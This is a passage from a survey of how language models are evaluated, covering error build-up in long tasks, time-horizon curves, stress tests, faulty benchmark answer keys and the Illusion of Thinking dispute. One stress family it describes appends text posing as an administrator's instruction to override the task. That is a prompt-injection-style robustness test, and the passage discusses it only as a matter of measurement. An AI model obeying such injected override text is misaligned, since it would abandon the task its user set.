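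Sinha and colleagues then tested whether step accuracy is constant. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is a failure to carry out a known procedure.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. Even for Qwen3-32B, the best of these open-weight models, the chance of having made no errors dropped below 50% within 15 turns. Longer inputs explained part of the decline. To look for another cause, the team rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model was wrong at turn 100. The team calls this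 self-conditioning, and suggests that it happens because language models learn to continue text in the way it began, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake likely.

Very large models mostly overcame the problem of long inputs over 100 turns, but they still repeated their own errors. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not repeat their errors, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason first, but telling them to check their work did not fully stop them from repeating errors.

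Reasoning also allowed models to do many more steps in a single answer. With a pass mark of 80%, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. On average, that is about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude Sonnet 4, a difference that a test of single additions would not show.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Their task accuracy measure also counts a run as failed after any error, although an agent writing software can often find and fix a bug. An agent that fixes its mistakes can complete far more steps than its step accuracy implies.

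### Why the average curve can mislead

Hamilton's curve suggests that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on, but in the adding experiment it became more likely, at least for models that don't reason first. Both can be true because METR's curve averages over tasks of different difficulty.

Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, with a constant hazard rate on each kind. Its half-life is one hour on the hard tasks and 16 hours on the easy ones. Across all tasks, 27% of runs fail in the first hour. By the ninth hour, almost all the runs on hard tasks have failed, so only about 4.5% of the remaining runs fail during that hour. The average hazard rate has fallen sixfold, although the agent never became more reliable on any task. Ord described the same effect for people of different ability.

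In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that any logistic time-horizon curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates, or from tasks on which the hazard rises. A Weibull fit with k below 1 is ambiguous in the same way, so Hamilton's estimates do not show that agents become more reliable during a task. Ord's first theory may still be right about individual tasks.

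Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. Agents tend to either pass every run of a given task or fail every run, so much of the average curve's gentle slope comes from differences between tasks, and the curve for any single task must be steeper. Zhao used this pattern to estimate k within tasks from METR's data. The estimates showed no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model, and they pointed to a rising hazard for the five strongest models in METR's original data.

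The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker in METR's newer data. A rising hazard appeared for three of the five strong models that Zhao could check with runs launched at different times. It appeared for none of the ten models in a separate analysis limited to tasks that METR had timed with people. The method also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer task, which METR's data cannot confirm because each task has only one length. Without that assumption, the result may mean only that difficulty grows faster than the time people need to complete a task.

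The average curve is enough to predict success on a randomly chosen task, but what produces the curve matters when someone tries to improve the agent. Clearing the agent's record halfway through a task may help if errors build up along the way, but it will change little if the agent fails because some tasks are beyond it.

### How much one model's slope is worth

Every horizon except the 50% one depends heavily on the curve's slope, and METR's March 2026 comparison of curves shows how easily a few results can change that slope. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. The fitting method penalises a curve more for results the curve made less probable, so one failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds as much penalty as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. The fit reduces this penalty by flattening the whole curve.

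METR demonstrated this by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. By the formula above, the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9, and the 99% horizon rose from about 20 seconds to roughly 4 minutes.

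A mistake in METR's method had a similar effect. Until March 2026, its software included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons. Errors in the recorded human times also tend to lower the 80% horizon, because when a task's recorded time is too short, a failure on it looks like a failure on an easy task.

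METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the results, including a Weibull curve, curves that allow for more failures on easy tasks, and simple moving averages. For Opus 4.6, the choice among reasonable methods changed the 80% horizon by a factor of 2, more than it changed the 50% horizon. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the model's results on the missing family. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all models predicted best. The Weibull curve and the ordinary logistic curve did about equally well.

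Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared slope did better on 11. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) provides a smaller check on the choice of curve, using problems from a website that combines mathematics and programming. Exponential decay and METR's logistic curve ranked models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary that doesn't show how a model's reasoning breaks down.

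If all models shared a slope, X and Y would rank in the same order at 80% as at 50%, because the 80% horizon would be the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model. That fraction was about a fifth in METR's fit, after it corrected for noise in the human times. Opus 4.6, for example, had a horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 30 minutes at 80%. The shared slope's better predictions suggest that, with 228 tasks, the error in estimating each model's slope is larger than the real differences between the slopes, but they don't prove that all models have the same slope.

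This leaves little support for claims about the slope of any single model. GPT-5 had a slope of about 0.84 in METR's original fit and 1.11 in Zhao's, which also used the original tasks. With a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the first slope gives a 99% horizon of 34 seconds and the second gives 2.2 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected its Weibull shape to be close to the human value. Hamilton's estimate was instead similar to those for other models. This puzzled Ord, who suspected that there was too little data on any one model.

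A slope estimated across many models is more useful than one estimated for a single model. It can show roughly how much shorter tasks must be for models to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, but it isn't suited to ranking two models with similar 50% horizons.

### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

An 80% horizon of one hour could mean that a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task of typical difficulty, or at a one-hour task picked at random. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, calls the first the typical horizon and the second the marginal horizon.

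The two definitions of the 80% horizon differ because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy tasks raise it. Suppose a third of one-hour tasks are typical, a third are much easier and a third are much harder. If the model solves 80% of the typical tasks, it might solve 99% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones, which averages 65%. The model averages 80% only on tasks short enough for it to solve about 94% of the typical ones. At 50%, the gains and losses cancel, so both definitions give the same horizon.

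Moss fitted a form of item response theory that allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, and found that the marginal 80% horizon was about a tenth of the typical one. He first concluded that METR was reporting the typical horizon and therefore overstating what models could do at 80% success. METR researchers replied that their curve is closer to the marginal definition, because they fit it to all tasks of each length, including hard ones. Moss accepted that METR's figure was not the typical horizon, but doubted that it was the marginal one.

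The estimates still differed. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss estimated a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of about 5 minutes, while METR's published figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had done a similar analysis using the marginal definition and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. That analysis separated tasks that people had been timed on from tasks whose length an expert had only estimated. Moss had combined them, so errors in the experts' estimates could look like differences in difficulty and shorten the marginal horizon.

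The marginal horizon is relevant to someone who knows only how long a task would take a person. Anyone who can recognise unusually hard tasks and avoid giving them to the model will get better results than this horizon predicts.

### Why there is no 99% horizon yet

Some work is worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when errors are serious and hard to spot. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each range of lengths, more than the 228 in METR's whole suite. Simple arithmetic also gives about 300, because a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row. Even a perfect score on that many tasks would therefore barely establish a 99% success rate.

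The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken or unfair, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. METR adds that the tasks would need to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time reliably. They would need to be varied too, since a test could easily miss a rare kind of task that a model fails in real use.

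Calculating a 99% horizon from the existing curve does not avoid the problem. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. A model that improves on very long tasks can get a lower 80% horizon, even if its results on short tasks haven't changed. Curves that agree in the middle of the range also differ at the ends. Ord notes that the Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. He considers the Weibull curve slightly more plausible before seeing any data, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

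METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends have been nearly the same. That is a reasonable guess, but hospitals and banks can't use it to work out how long a task they can safely hand over today.

### Comparing agents with people

One proposal defines an agent's horizon without choosing a success rate. Because people also fail long tasks, the horizon could be the longest task on which the agent is still more reliable than METR's human test-takers. This is the task length at which the agent's curve crosses the human curve, just as the curves of X and Y cross at 65 minutes.

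The proposal corrects an oddity in fixed success rates. METR's human curve, extended far beyond the data, predicts that people would complete only about 3% of month-long tasks, so requiring 80% from a machine would set a standard that the people in the comparison could not meet. The proposal also changes the assessment of particular models. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the human test-takers. The human curve was flatter, though, and crossed GPT-5's at about four and a half hours, so people were more reliable than GPT-5 on tasks longer than that.

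The method is weak because the crossing point depends on the difference between two slopes, and neither is known well. When the curves are almost parallel, a tiny change in either one moves the crossing a very long way. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 crossed the human curve at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. If METR's test-takers had succeeded on half of the 16-hour tasks instead of the 22% their curve implies, the crossing would have been at 36 minutes.

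Such a change in the human results is quite possible, because better incentives might have prevented some of the failures. Ord pointed out that the human curve may also be flat partly because it combines people of different ability. A sounder comparison would give people and agents the same tasks and report both success rates at each length. It would not depend on a fitted slope, and would apply only to lengths that both had attempted.

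## Stress tests and degradation curves

A time horizon shows how well a model does as tasks get longer, under conditions the tester has chosen. Conditions in real use are often worse. A user may misspell words, paste in ten irrelevant emails, or add an instruction that contradicts an earlier one. A stress test keeps the task the same and worsens the conditions. The resulting degradation curve plots the model's success rate against the severity of the stress.

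### Harder tasks and worse conditions

Multiplying two six-digit numbers is a harder task than multiplying two three-digit numbers. Putting the three-digit problem at the end of a long, irrelevant report makes the conditions worse without changing the task. A model that fails the six-digit problem may lack the skill, while one that fails the three-digit problem only when the report is included has the skill but can't always use it. Its user can prevent the failure by deleting the report. Making a puzzle larger also makes the task harder, and some models' success rates drop suddenly as puzzles grow.

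Adding instructions to a request increases the load on the model and also gives it more chances to fail. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites an example from *When Instructions Multiply* (2025). GPT-4o followed a single instruction 94% of the time. With ten instructions, it followed each one 85% of the time but followed all ten in only 21% of its answers. If the ten successes were independent, the expected figure would be 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The added load lowered success on each instruction by only nine points, so most of the fall from 94% to 21% comes from counting an answer as a failure if it misses any of the ten instructions.

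The tester also has to decide what counts as success, because a model can break down in ways accuracy doesn't measure. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave models mathematics problems in eight languages and told them to reason and answer in the language of the question. When the Bengali problems went from low to medium difficulty, one DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9%, but the share of its answers in Bengali fell from 98.1% to 0.5%. An accuracy curve alone would show no breakdown, although a reader who knows only Bengali could use almost none of the answers.

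### Building a graded stress test

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) shows how to build a test with several levels of stress. It starts from 100 school mathematics problems and alters them in seven ways, which it calls families, each at five levels of severity.

The tester first needs a baseline. Golsefid gave each of four models the 100 unaltered problems three times and averaged the results. Every later result is compared with the baseline, so a lucky run there would make the model look fragile if it weren't averaged with others.

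The next step is to grade the changes by severity. Six of the families reword the problem, add typing errors, change the layout, insert irrelevant sentences, pad the text with background, or append conflicting instructions. A language model wrote the altered versions, but they weren't always as severe as Golsefid had requested. Golsefid therefore assigned each version a level based on how far it departed from the original, measured mostly by the share of characters that had changed. A version requested at level three that had changed only as much as level two went into level two.

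The levels of a stress test may not get steadily harder for the model, even when they are carefully measured. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) added increasingly toxic language to questions and found that the damage grew with the toxicity in only four of seven models. For the other three, the toxicity level at which performance broke down would mean little.

The tester must also check that the right answer hasn't changed. Golsefid used a program to confirm that the numbers in each problem were intact, and language models to judge whether its meaning had changed. These checks rejected 1,200 of 5,673 versions. The checks work best for typing errors and layout. Conflicting instructions are more debatable, because at the highest level the added text is presented as an administrator's instruction to override the task. Golsefid counts obeying it as a failure, but in some real systems an administrator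 would have that authority.

Repeated runs are useful under stress too, but Golsefid ran each altered problem once and relied on having many different versions at each level.

Finally, the tester needs a rule for identifying the collapse point, the stress level at which the model breaks down. Golsefid defines it as the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own baseline. A model with a baseline accuracy of 90% collapses when its accuracy drops below 72%.

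This rule can produce false alarms by chance. Suppose stress lowers that model's true accuracy to 76.5% at every level, which is not a collapse. With 120 tests per level, roughly the average in Golsefid's smaller families, the standard error is 3.9 points. The measured accuracy has about a 12% chance of falling below 72% at any one level, and nearly a 50% chance of doing so at at least one of the five. Requiring accuracy to stay below the threshold at the next level would remove most of these false alarms.

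### Seven families of stress

The table gives each model's collapse point in the six families that leave the right answer unchanged:

| Stress | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | none | none | none | none |
| Typing errors | none | none | none | level 2 |
| Layout | none | none | none | none |
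| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| Background padding | none | none | level 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |

No two of these models had the same baseline, so the study can't show directly whether models that score equally without stress differ under it. The two models with the closest baselines, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, collapsed at the same points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini were five points apart at baseline and differed much more under stress, because GPT-4o mini broke down when the problem contained extra material and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not.

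The most surprising result is that Phi-4-mini, which was 17 points behind GPT-4o mini at baseline, scored higher once the problems had extra text. Golsefid's stability score, an average accuracy that gives more weight to heavily altered problems, was 78% for Phi-4-mini with background padding and 65% for GPT-4o mini. Phi-4-mini's score was also above its own baseline, which is odd because a stress test is meant to make problems harder. The versions that passed the checks may have come disproportionately from the easier problems. If so, a fairer baseline would use the same mix of problems.

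The seventh family removes something the model needs to answer, so the right response is to point out the problem. This changes the task, and the five levels are different kinds of unanswerable question rather than increasing amounts of the same stress. The models scored 92% to 95% when information was missing, but when the question rested on an impossible premise, three models scored 7% or 8% and Phi-4-mini scored 47%. The prompt included an instruction to return a final number, which may have made the models less likely to point out the problem.

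These questions distort the study's overall degradation curve. Averaged over all seven families, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98% at baseline to 65% at level five, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 94% to 46%. Golsefid attributes most of the sudden drop at level five to the impossible premises. Both models kept their accuracy through level five in the table's first five families, so the overall curve does not show a general collapse under heavy stress.

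### From 8,000 to a million tokens

Developers advertise long inputs more than any other stress, because they publish the maximum length each model accepts, measured in tokens (words and pieces of words). *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at eight lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to a million, or roughly 750,000 English words. Seven kinds of task came in graded lengths. They included finding facts, combining scattered information, answering questions about software and learning from examples. An eighth, general reading and analysis, used texts at their original lengths.

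The team summarised each degradation curve by the area under it. For each pair of neighbouring lengths, they averaged the two scores and multiplied by the distance between the lengths. They then added up the results and divided the total by the full range of lengths. Because each length is double the one before, the stretch from 128,000 tokens to a million makes up 88% of the range and carries most of the weight in the final score.

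Curves with different shapes can have nearly the same area under them, just as different patterns of errors can produce the same average. A model that scores 60 at every length gets an area score of 60, while one that scores 80 up to 512,000 tokens and 0 at a million gets 59.8. The second model is better for 300,000-token documents and the first is better for million-token documents, so the full curves are worth publishing.

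Some of the 26 models did nearly equally well up to 128,000 tokens and then separated:

| Model | Score, 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | Score, 8,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 64.4 | 50.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 (reasoning) | 64.3 | 47.1 |
| GLM-5 (reasoning) | 64.3 | 44.3 |
| GLM-5.1 (reasoning) | 63.9 | 46.4 |

The margins of error are about 1.5 points, so the 5-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and the 6-point gap between Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5 are unlikely to be due to chance. Other models that were nearly tied on the shorter range were still nearly tied on the full one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for example, was half a point behind GPT-5.4 on the shorter range and 0.6 points behind on the full one.

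The losses also varied with the kind of task. When the range grew from 128,000 tokens to a million, GPT-5.2's score fell from 88 to 47 on finding facts and from 75 to 31 on answering questions from documents. It still scored 98 on learning from examples. These scores would be a reason to avoid GPT-5.2 for searching large archives, but not for learning from long lists of examples.

Two features of the test design complicate these results. When a text was longer than a model accepts, the testers cut out the middle, so part of the decline comes from material the model never received. This probably explains some of the sudden drops, such as GLM-4.7's fall from 30 at 128,000 tokens to 7 at 256,000. Length also makes some of the tasks themselves harder. A longer text in the fact-finding task only adds material around the same eight facts, but in a task about networks of connected points, it describes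 a larger network, which is a harder problem.

Adding the longer texts moved only 7 of the 26 models by two or more places, and the ranking based on the five shorter lengths had a correlation of 0.976 with the full ranking. That figure overstates how well results on short texts predict results on long ones, because the full score includes the shorter lengths and both scores include the same general reading score. But the relationship would still be strong after a generous correction for this overlap.

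### Instruction load

In a task built by Kutomanov, the model gets a meaningless text made of common nouns and a list of rules such as "replace *lake* with *stone*", and it must copy out the text with every replacement made. Each rule applies to a different word, so adding rules never creates a conflict. A program can compute the correct word for every position. The tester can use hundreds of rules and can independently vary the number of rules, the length of the text and the share of words that need replacing.

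Kutomanov tested one model, GPT-4o mini, on 2,958 requests containing 642,430 words to replace. Each doubling of the number of rules lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement by about 0.43, which multiplies the odds by 0.65. The model applied rules late in the list less accurately than early ones. The share of words to replace mattered more than the number of rules. Going from rare replacements to replacing every word lowered the log-odds by about nine, while lengthening the list from one rule to about a hundred lowered them by just under three. A word's position in the answer had the largest effect. Beyond the opening stretch, each doubling of a word's distance from the start lowered the log-odds by about 2.7, which adds up to about 18 by the end of the longest texts.

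GPT-4o mini also lost its place in a third of the requests, skipping lines or stopping early. Doubling the length of the text multiplied the odds of these errors by about 11, while the number of rules had no effect on them once length and density were fixed. The model therefore failed in two separate ways, which a single curve of success against the number of rules would have combined.

The paper's main result is an "instruction capacity" of 37 or 38 rules at 95% success, or 18 or 19 when every word needs replacing. Kutomanov adds up how much of the model's reserve each rule uses and finds the number of rules that exhausts it. This differs from a breakdown point, which would be the number of rules at which 95% of replacements are correct. With 38 rules and the same ideal conditions, the fitted formula gives a single replacement a success rate above 99.9%. Those conditions also can't occur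 with 38 rules, because they combine a short text with rare replacements, and 38 rules need at least 38 words to replace. The capacity may be useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how many instructions GPT-4o mini can safely follow.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, extended the method from one model to seven and found capacities from 10 to 36 rules, with capacity now defined at 50% success. The models ranked differently on how far into a long answer they stayed accurate. The wide range of capacities suggests that load separates models well, but showing that it reveals something ordinary scores miss would require comparing models whose ordinary scores are equal. *When Instructions Multiply* comes closer to this comparison, as it found substantial gaps in following many instructions between models with comparable scores on MMLU. However,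 MMLU tests academic knowledge, so those models may have differed at following even a few instructions.

Strict scoring can hide differences between models. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules about the form of an answer and counted the answers that broke none. By 80 rules, the count was zero for every model. If successes are independent, a model that follows each rule 95% of the time will follow all 80 in 1.7% of its answers, and one that follows each rule 90% of the time will do so in 0.02%. With 20 trials per condition, both would normally score zero. With ten rules, the same two models would score 60% and 35%.

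### Three yardsticks for the same fall

Suppose stress lowers one model's accuracy from 90% to 80% and another's from 50% to 40%. Which of them is more robust depends on how the tester measures the fall:

| Fall in accuracy | Points lost | Share of successes lost | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 10 | 11% | 0.81 |
| 50% to 40% | 10 | 20% | 0.41 |

If a stronger model's success rate falls from 90% to 80% and a weaker model's falls from 50% to 40%, both lose 10 percentage points. As a ratio, the stronger model's drop looks milder, because it keeps 89% of its successes while the weaker model keeps 80%. In log-odds, the stronger model's drop looks twice as bad, because its odds of success fall from 9:1 to 4:1, while the weaker model's fall from 1:1 to 2:3. The stronger model's drop also looks worse when counting failures, which double in the stronger model and rise by a fifth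 in the weaker one.

The studies above measure degradation differently. Golsefid's collapse rule and Huang and colleagues' measure of decay are ratios, while Kutomanov uses log-odds. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the simple drop in accuracy among the standard measures. The choice of measure can change which model appears to degrade more. When Huang and colleagues extended the range to a million tokens, GPT-5.4 lost more points than Qwen3-30B (10.2 versus 8.8) but a smaller share of its earlier score (14% versus 26%).

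The same stress can also reduce accuracy by very different amounts, depending on a model's initial accuracy. In the Rasch model, a stress that makes every item harder by the same amount lowers every model's log-odds of success equally on each item. If all the items start out equally difficult and the drop is 0.81 logits, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, from 50% to 31%, or from 20% to 10%. The middle model loses almost twice as many percentage points as the others, while the weakest loses the largest share of its initial accuracy, so either could seem the most fragile even though the stress affected all three equally.

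Claims about size and robustness are hard to judge when robustness is measured in points lost. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models on reworded questions from three benchmarks. Larger models were more fragile than smaller ones on MMLU but more robust on SQuAD, a reading test, and AMEGA, a test of applying medical guidelines. The MMLU result may partly come from counting points. Its questions have four options, so a small model that scores 35% can lose only ten points before it does no better than guessing, while a model that scores 85% can lose sixty.

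The right measure of degradation depends on the purpose. A drop in percentage points gives the number of extra failures per hundred tasks, which is what a user has to deal with. A change in log-odds is better for comparing the sensitivity of models with different baselines, provided neither is close to the floor or ceiling. If testers publish the success rates before and after the stress, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

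### Do ordinary scores predict stressed ones?

The classic case for stress tests comes from D'Amour and colleagues, who in 2020 trained image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The classifiers had practically the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy on pixelated images varied much more. The team found similar results in medical imaging and language. They called the cause underspecification, meaning that many different solutions fit the training data equally well and score about the same on the ordinary test. Those solutions perform differently when conditions change.

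Other research from the same period suggested the opposite. In 2020 Taori and colleagues compared 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. For natural changes, such as newly collected photographs, a model's accuracy on the standard test largely predicted its accuracy under the new conditions. Most methods designed to make models robust improved accuracy under those conditions little beyond what standard accuracy predicted. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues found the same relationship for many kinds of model and several changes of data, including changes in satellite images and wildlife photographs. They also found exceptions, including some artificial distortions and images of tissue from a different hospital.

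The two findings are compatible because Taori and Miller compared models of widely varying accuracy, while D'Amour compared models with nearly identical accuracy. Suppose stress lowers every model's score by the same number of points, give or take about two. Ordinary and stressed scores will then have a correlation of about 0.99 among models whose ordinary scores are spread evenly over 40 points, but about 0.14 among models whose ordinary scores are within one point of each other.

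Work on language models in 2025 and 2026 fits this pattern, at least for mild stress. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing benchmark questions lowered accuracy but left the ranking of models largely intact. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) also found almost no change in the ranks of public models. To check whether their method could detect a change, the researchers in the 2026 study trained some models on the test questions. When they reworded the GSM8K questions, two of those models fell by 17 and 10 places.

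*Brittlebench* (2026) seems to contradict this. Small changes such as typing errors or extra spaces altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. But a swap between two closely matched models is enough to change the order, so this figure can be high even when the strong and weak models never trade places. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, different prompts moved individual models by up to seven places out of 15 on the overall score. But the models in the middle were so close together that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 was worth several places, and the top and bottom groups stayed the same.

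In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, rewording also changed model rankings more on the reading and medical tests, where models have to work through a text or a guideline, than on the other tests.

Models with nearly equal scores have moved further apart under heavier stress, as the long-text scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 show. Kutomanov cites another case from Switch-SWE, a software repair test in which the model has to switch between unfinished tasks. Without switching, GLM-5.3 solved 49.0% of the tasks and Kimi K3 solved 48.0%. With switching, they solved 43.0% and 34.5%. Kimi K3 lost more both in percentage points and as a share of its original score, and a buyer who had seen only the scores without switching would have had no reason to expect this.

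## When a failure is not a limit of ability

Ability estimates, time horizons and degradation curves all count a failed item as evidence that the model lacks an ability. That inference is safe only if the item has a correct answer that the grader will accept, the model has enough room to write it, the elicitation brings out the model's best work, and the model makes a full effort. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the test may have measured something other than the model's limit.

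### Faulty questions and answer keys

*Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) describes a model that was marked wrong for a correct answer to a question in SciBench, a set of science problems from textbooks. In the question, two events have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the probability that at least one happens is 0.9. The probability that both happen is therefore 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.9, or 0.4. The answer key gives 0.9, which is impossible because two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens.

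Errors in benchmark tasks can be common. *SALUS* (2026) checked 200 random tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, and found errors in 68 (34%). Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 27% and 41%. BIRD's makers had reviewed the benchmark and published an update in November 2025, but it left 47 of the 68 faulty tasks unchanged.

Faulty items matter more as models improve. Suppose 5 of 100 items have wrong answer keys. A model that can solve half the items will fail about 52, and at most five of those failures will come from the wrong keys. A model that can solve 98% will fail about seven, and five of those failures will come from the wrong keys.

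The quickest way to find wrong answer keys is to look where a strong model disagrees with them. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, rechecked questions where one system's confident answers had been marked wrong. According to the paper, this doesn't reveal the error rate of the whole test. It also favours that system, since reviewers would never notice a wrong key that matched one of its mistakes. The reviewers kept the key in about 95 cases where a capable system disagreed with it but they couldn't prove it wrong.

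### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute over what failures mean began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles. They chose puzzles because a tester can make them larger without changing the rules, and a program can check every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
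| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in line with n |

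The team ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size and compared reasoning models with versions that answer directly. On small puzzles, the direct versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones both kinds' accuracy fell to zero.

The reasoning models also wrote longer chains of reasoning as the puzzles grew, until close to the size at which accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, although most runs were far below the token limit. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Giving the models an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping hardly changed the size at which their accuracy collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models do not develop reasoning skills that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

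That limit varied oddly between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

### Lawsen's reply and its correction

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus as its first author, blamed the collapse on the design of the test. One of its objections is plainly right. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and marked every answer to them as a failure.

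The comment also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long to fit within the token limits. Its first version assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step, so the length of the answer grows with the square of the number of moves. It calculated that the largest puzzle that would fit had seven or eight disks, which is where the collapse began. The assumption was wrong because the prompt asked for a complete list with each attempted solution, not after each move. The arithmetic was also wrong, as the printed formula gives limits of six and seven disks.

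The revised version put the limits at 12 to 13 disks and conceded that the collapse came well below that. A rough calculation gives a similar result. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens allow 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191).

Opus and Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. The models did very well, using under 5,000 tokens, though they were tested in only a few trials. This suggests that the models had learned the method, or at least memorized a program that many textbooks contain. It doesn't show that they could carry out all 32,767 moves themselves.

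Shojaee and colleagues also revised their paper, dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs, and defended the rest. In Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and within about the first 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten. A token limit, which can cut an answer short, doesn't explain wrong moves this early.

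### Replications with solvable puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both contested tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using ten trials per setting. For River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. The team thinks the smaller puzzle is harder because it has very few valid solutions, which leaves little room for error.

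The impossible puzzles therefore explain the failures at six pairs and above, but not those at three pairs, where the puzzle has a solution and the models Apple tested still got it wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the three-pair puzzle, so those failures reflected the particular models tested. River Crossing also has no single number of pairs beyond which models fail, because success can fall and then rise again as pairs are added and the boat gets bigger.

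Tower of Hanoi remained difficult. To rule out the token limit as the cause, the team asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing the puzzle.

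Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that the puzzle's complexity caused the failures, but their experiment doesn't rule out accumulated errors. Splitting the answer into short pieces doesn't reduce the number of moves the model has to get right, and a wrong move in one piece carries over into the next.

### A cliff that comes from the axis

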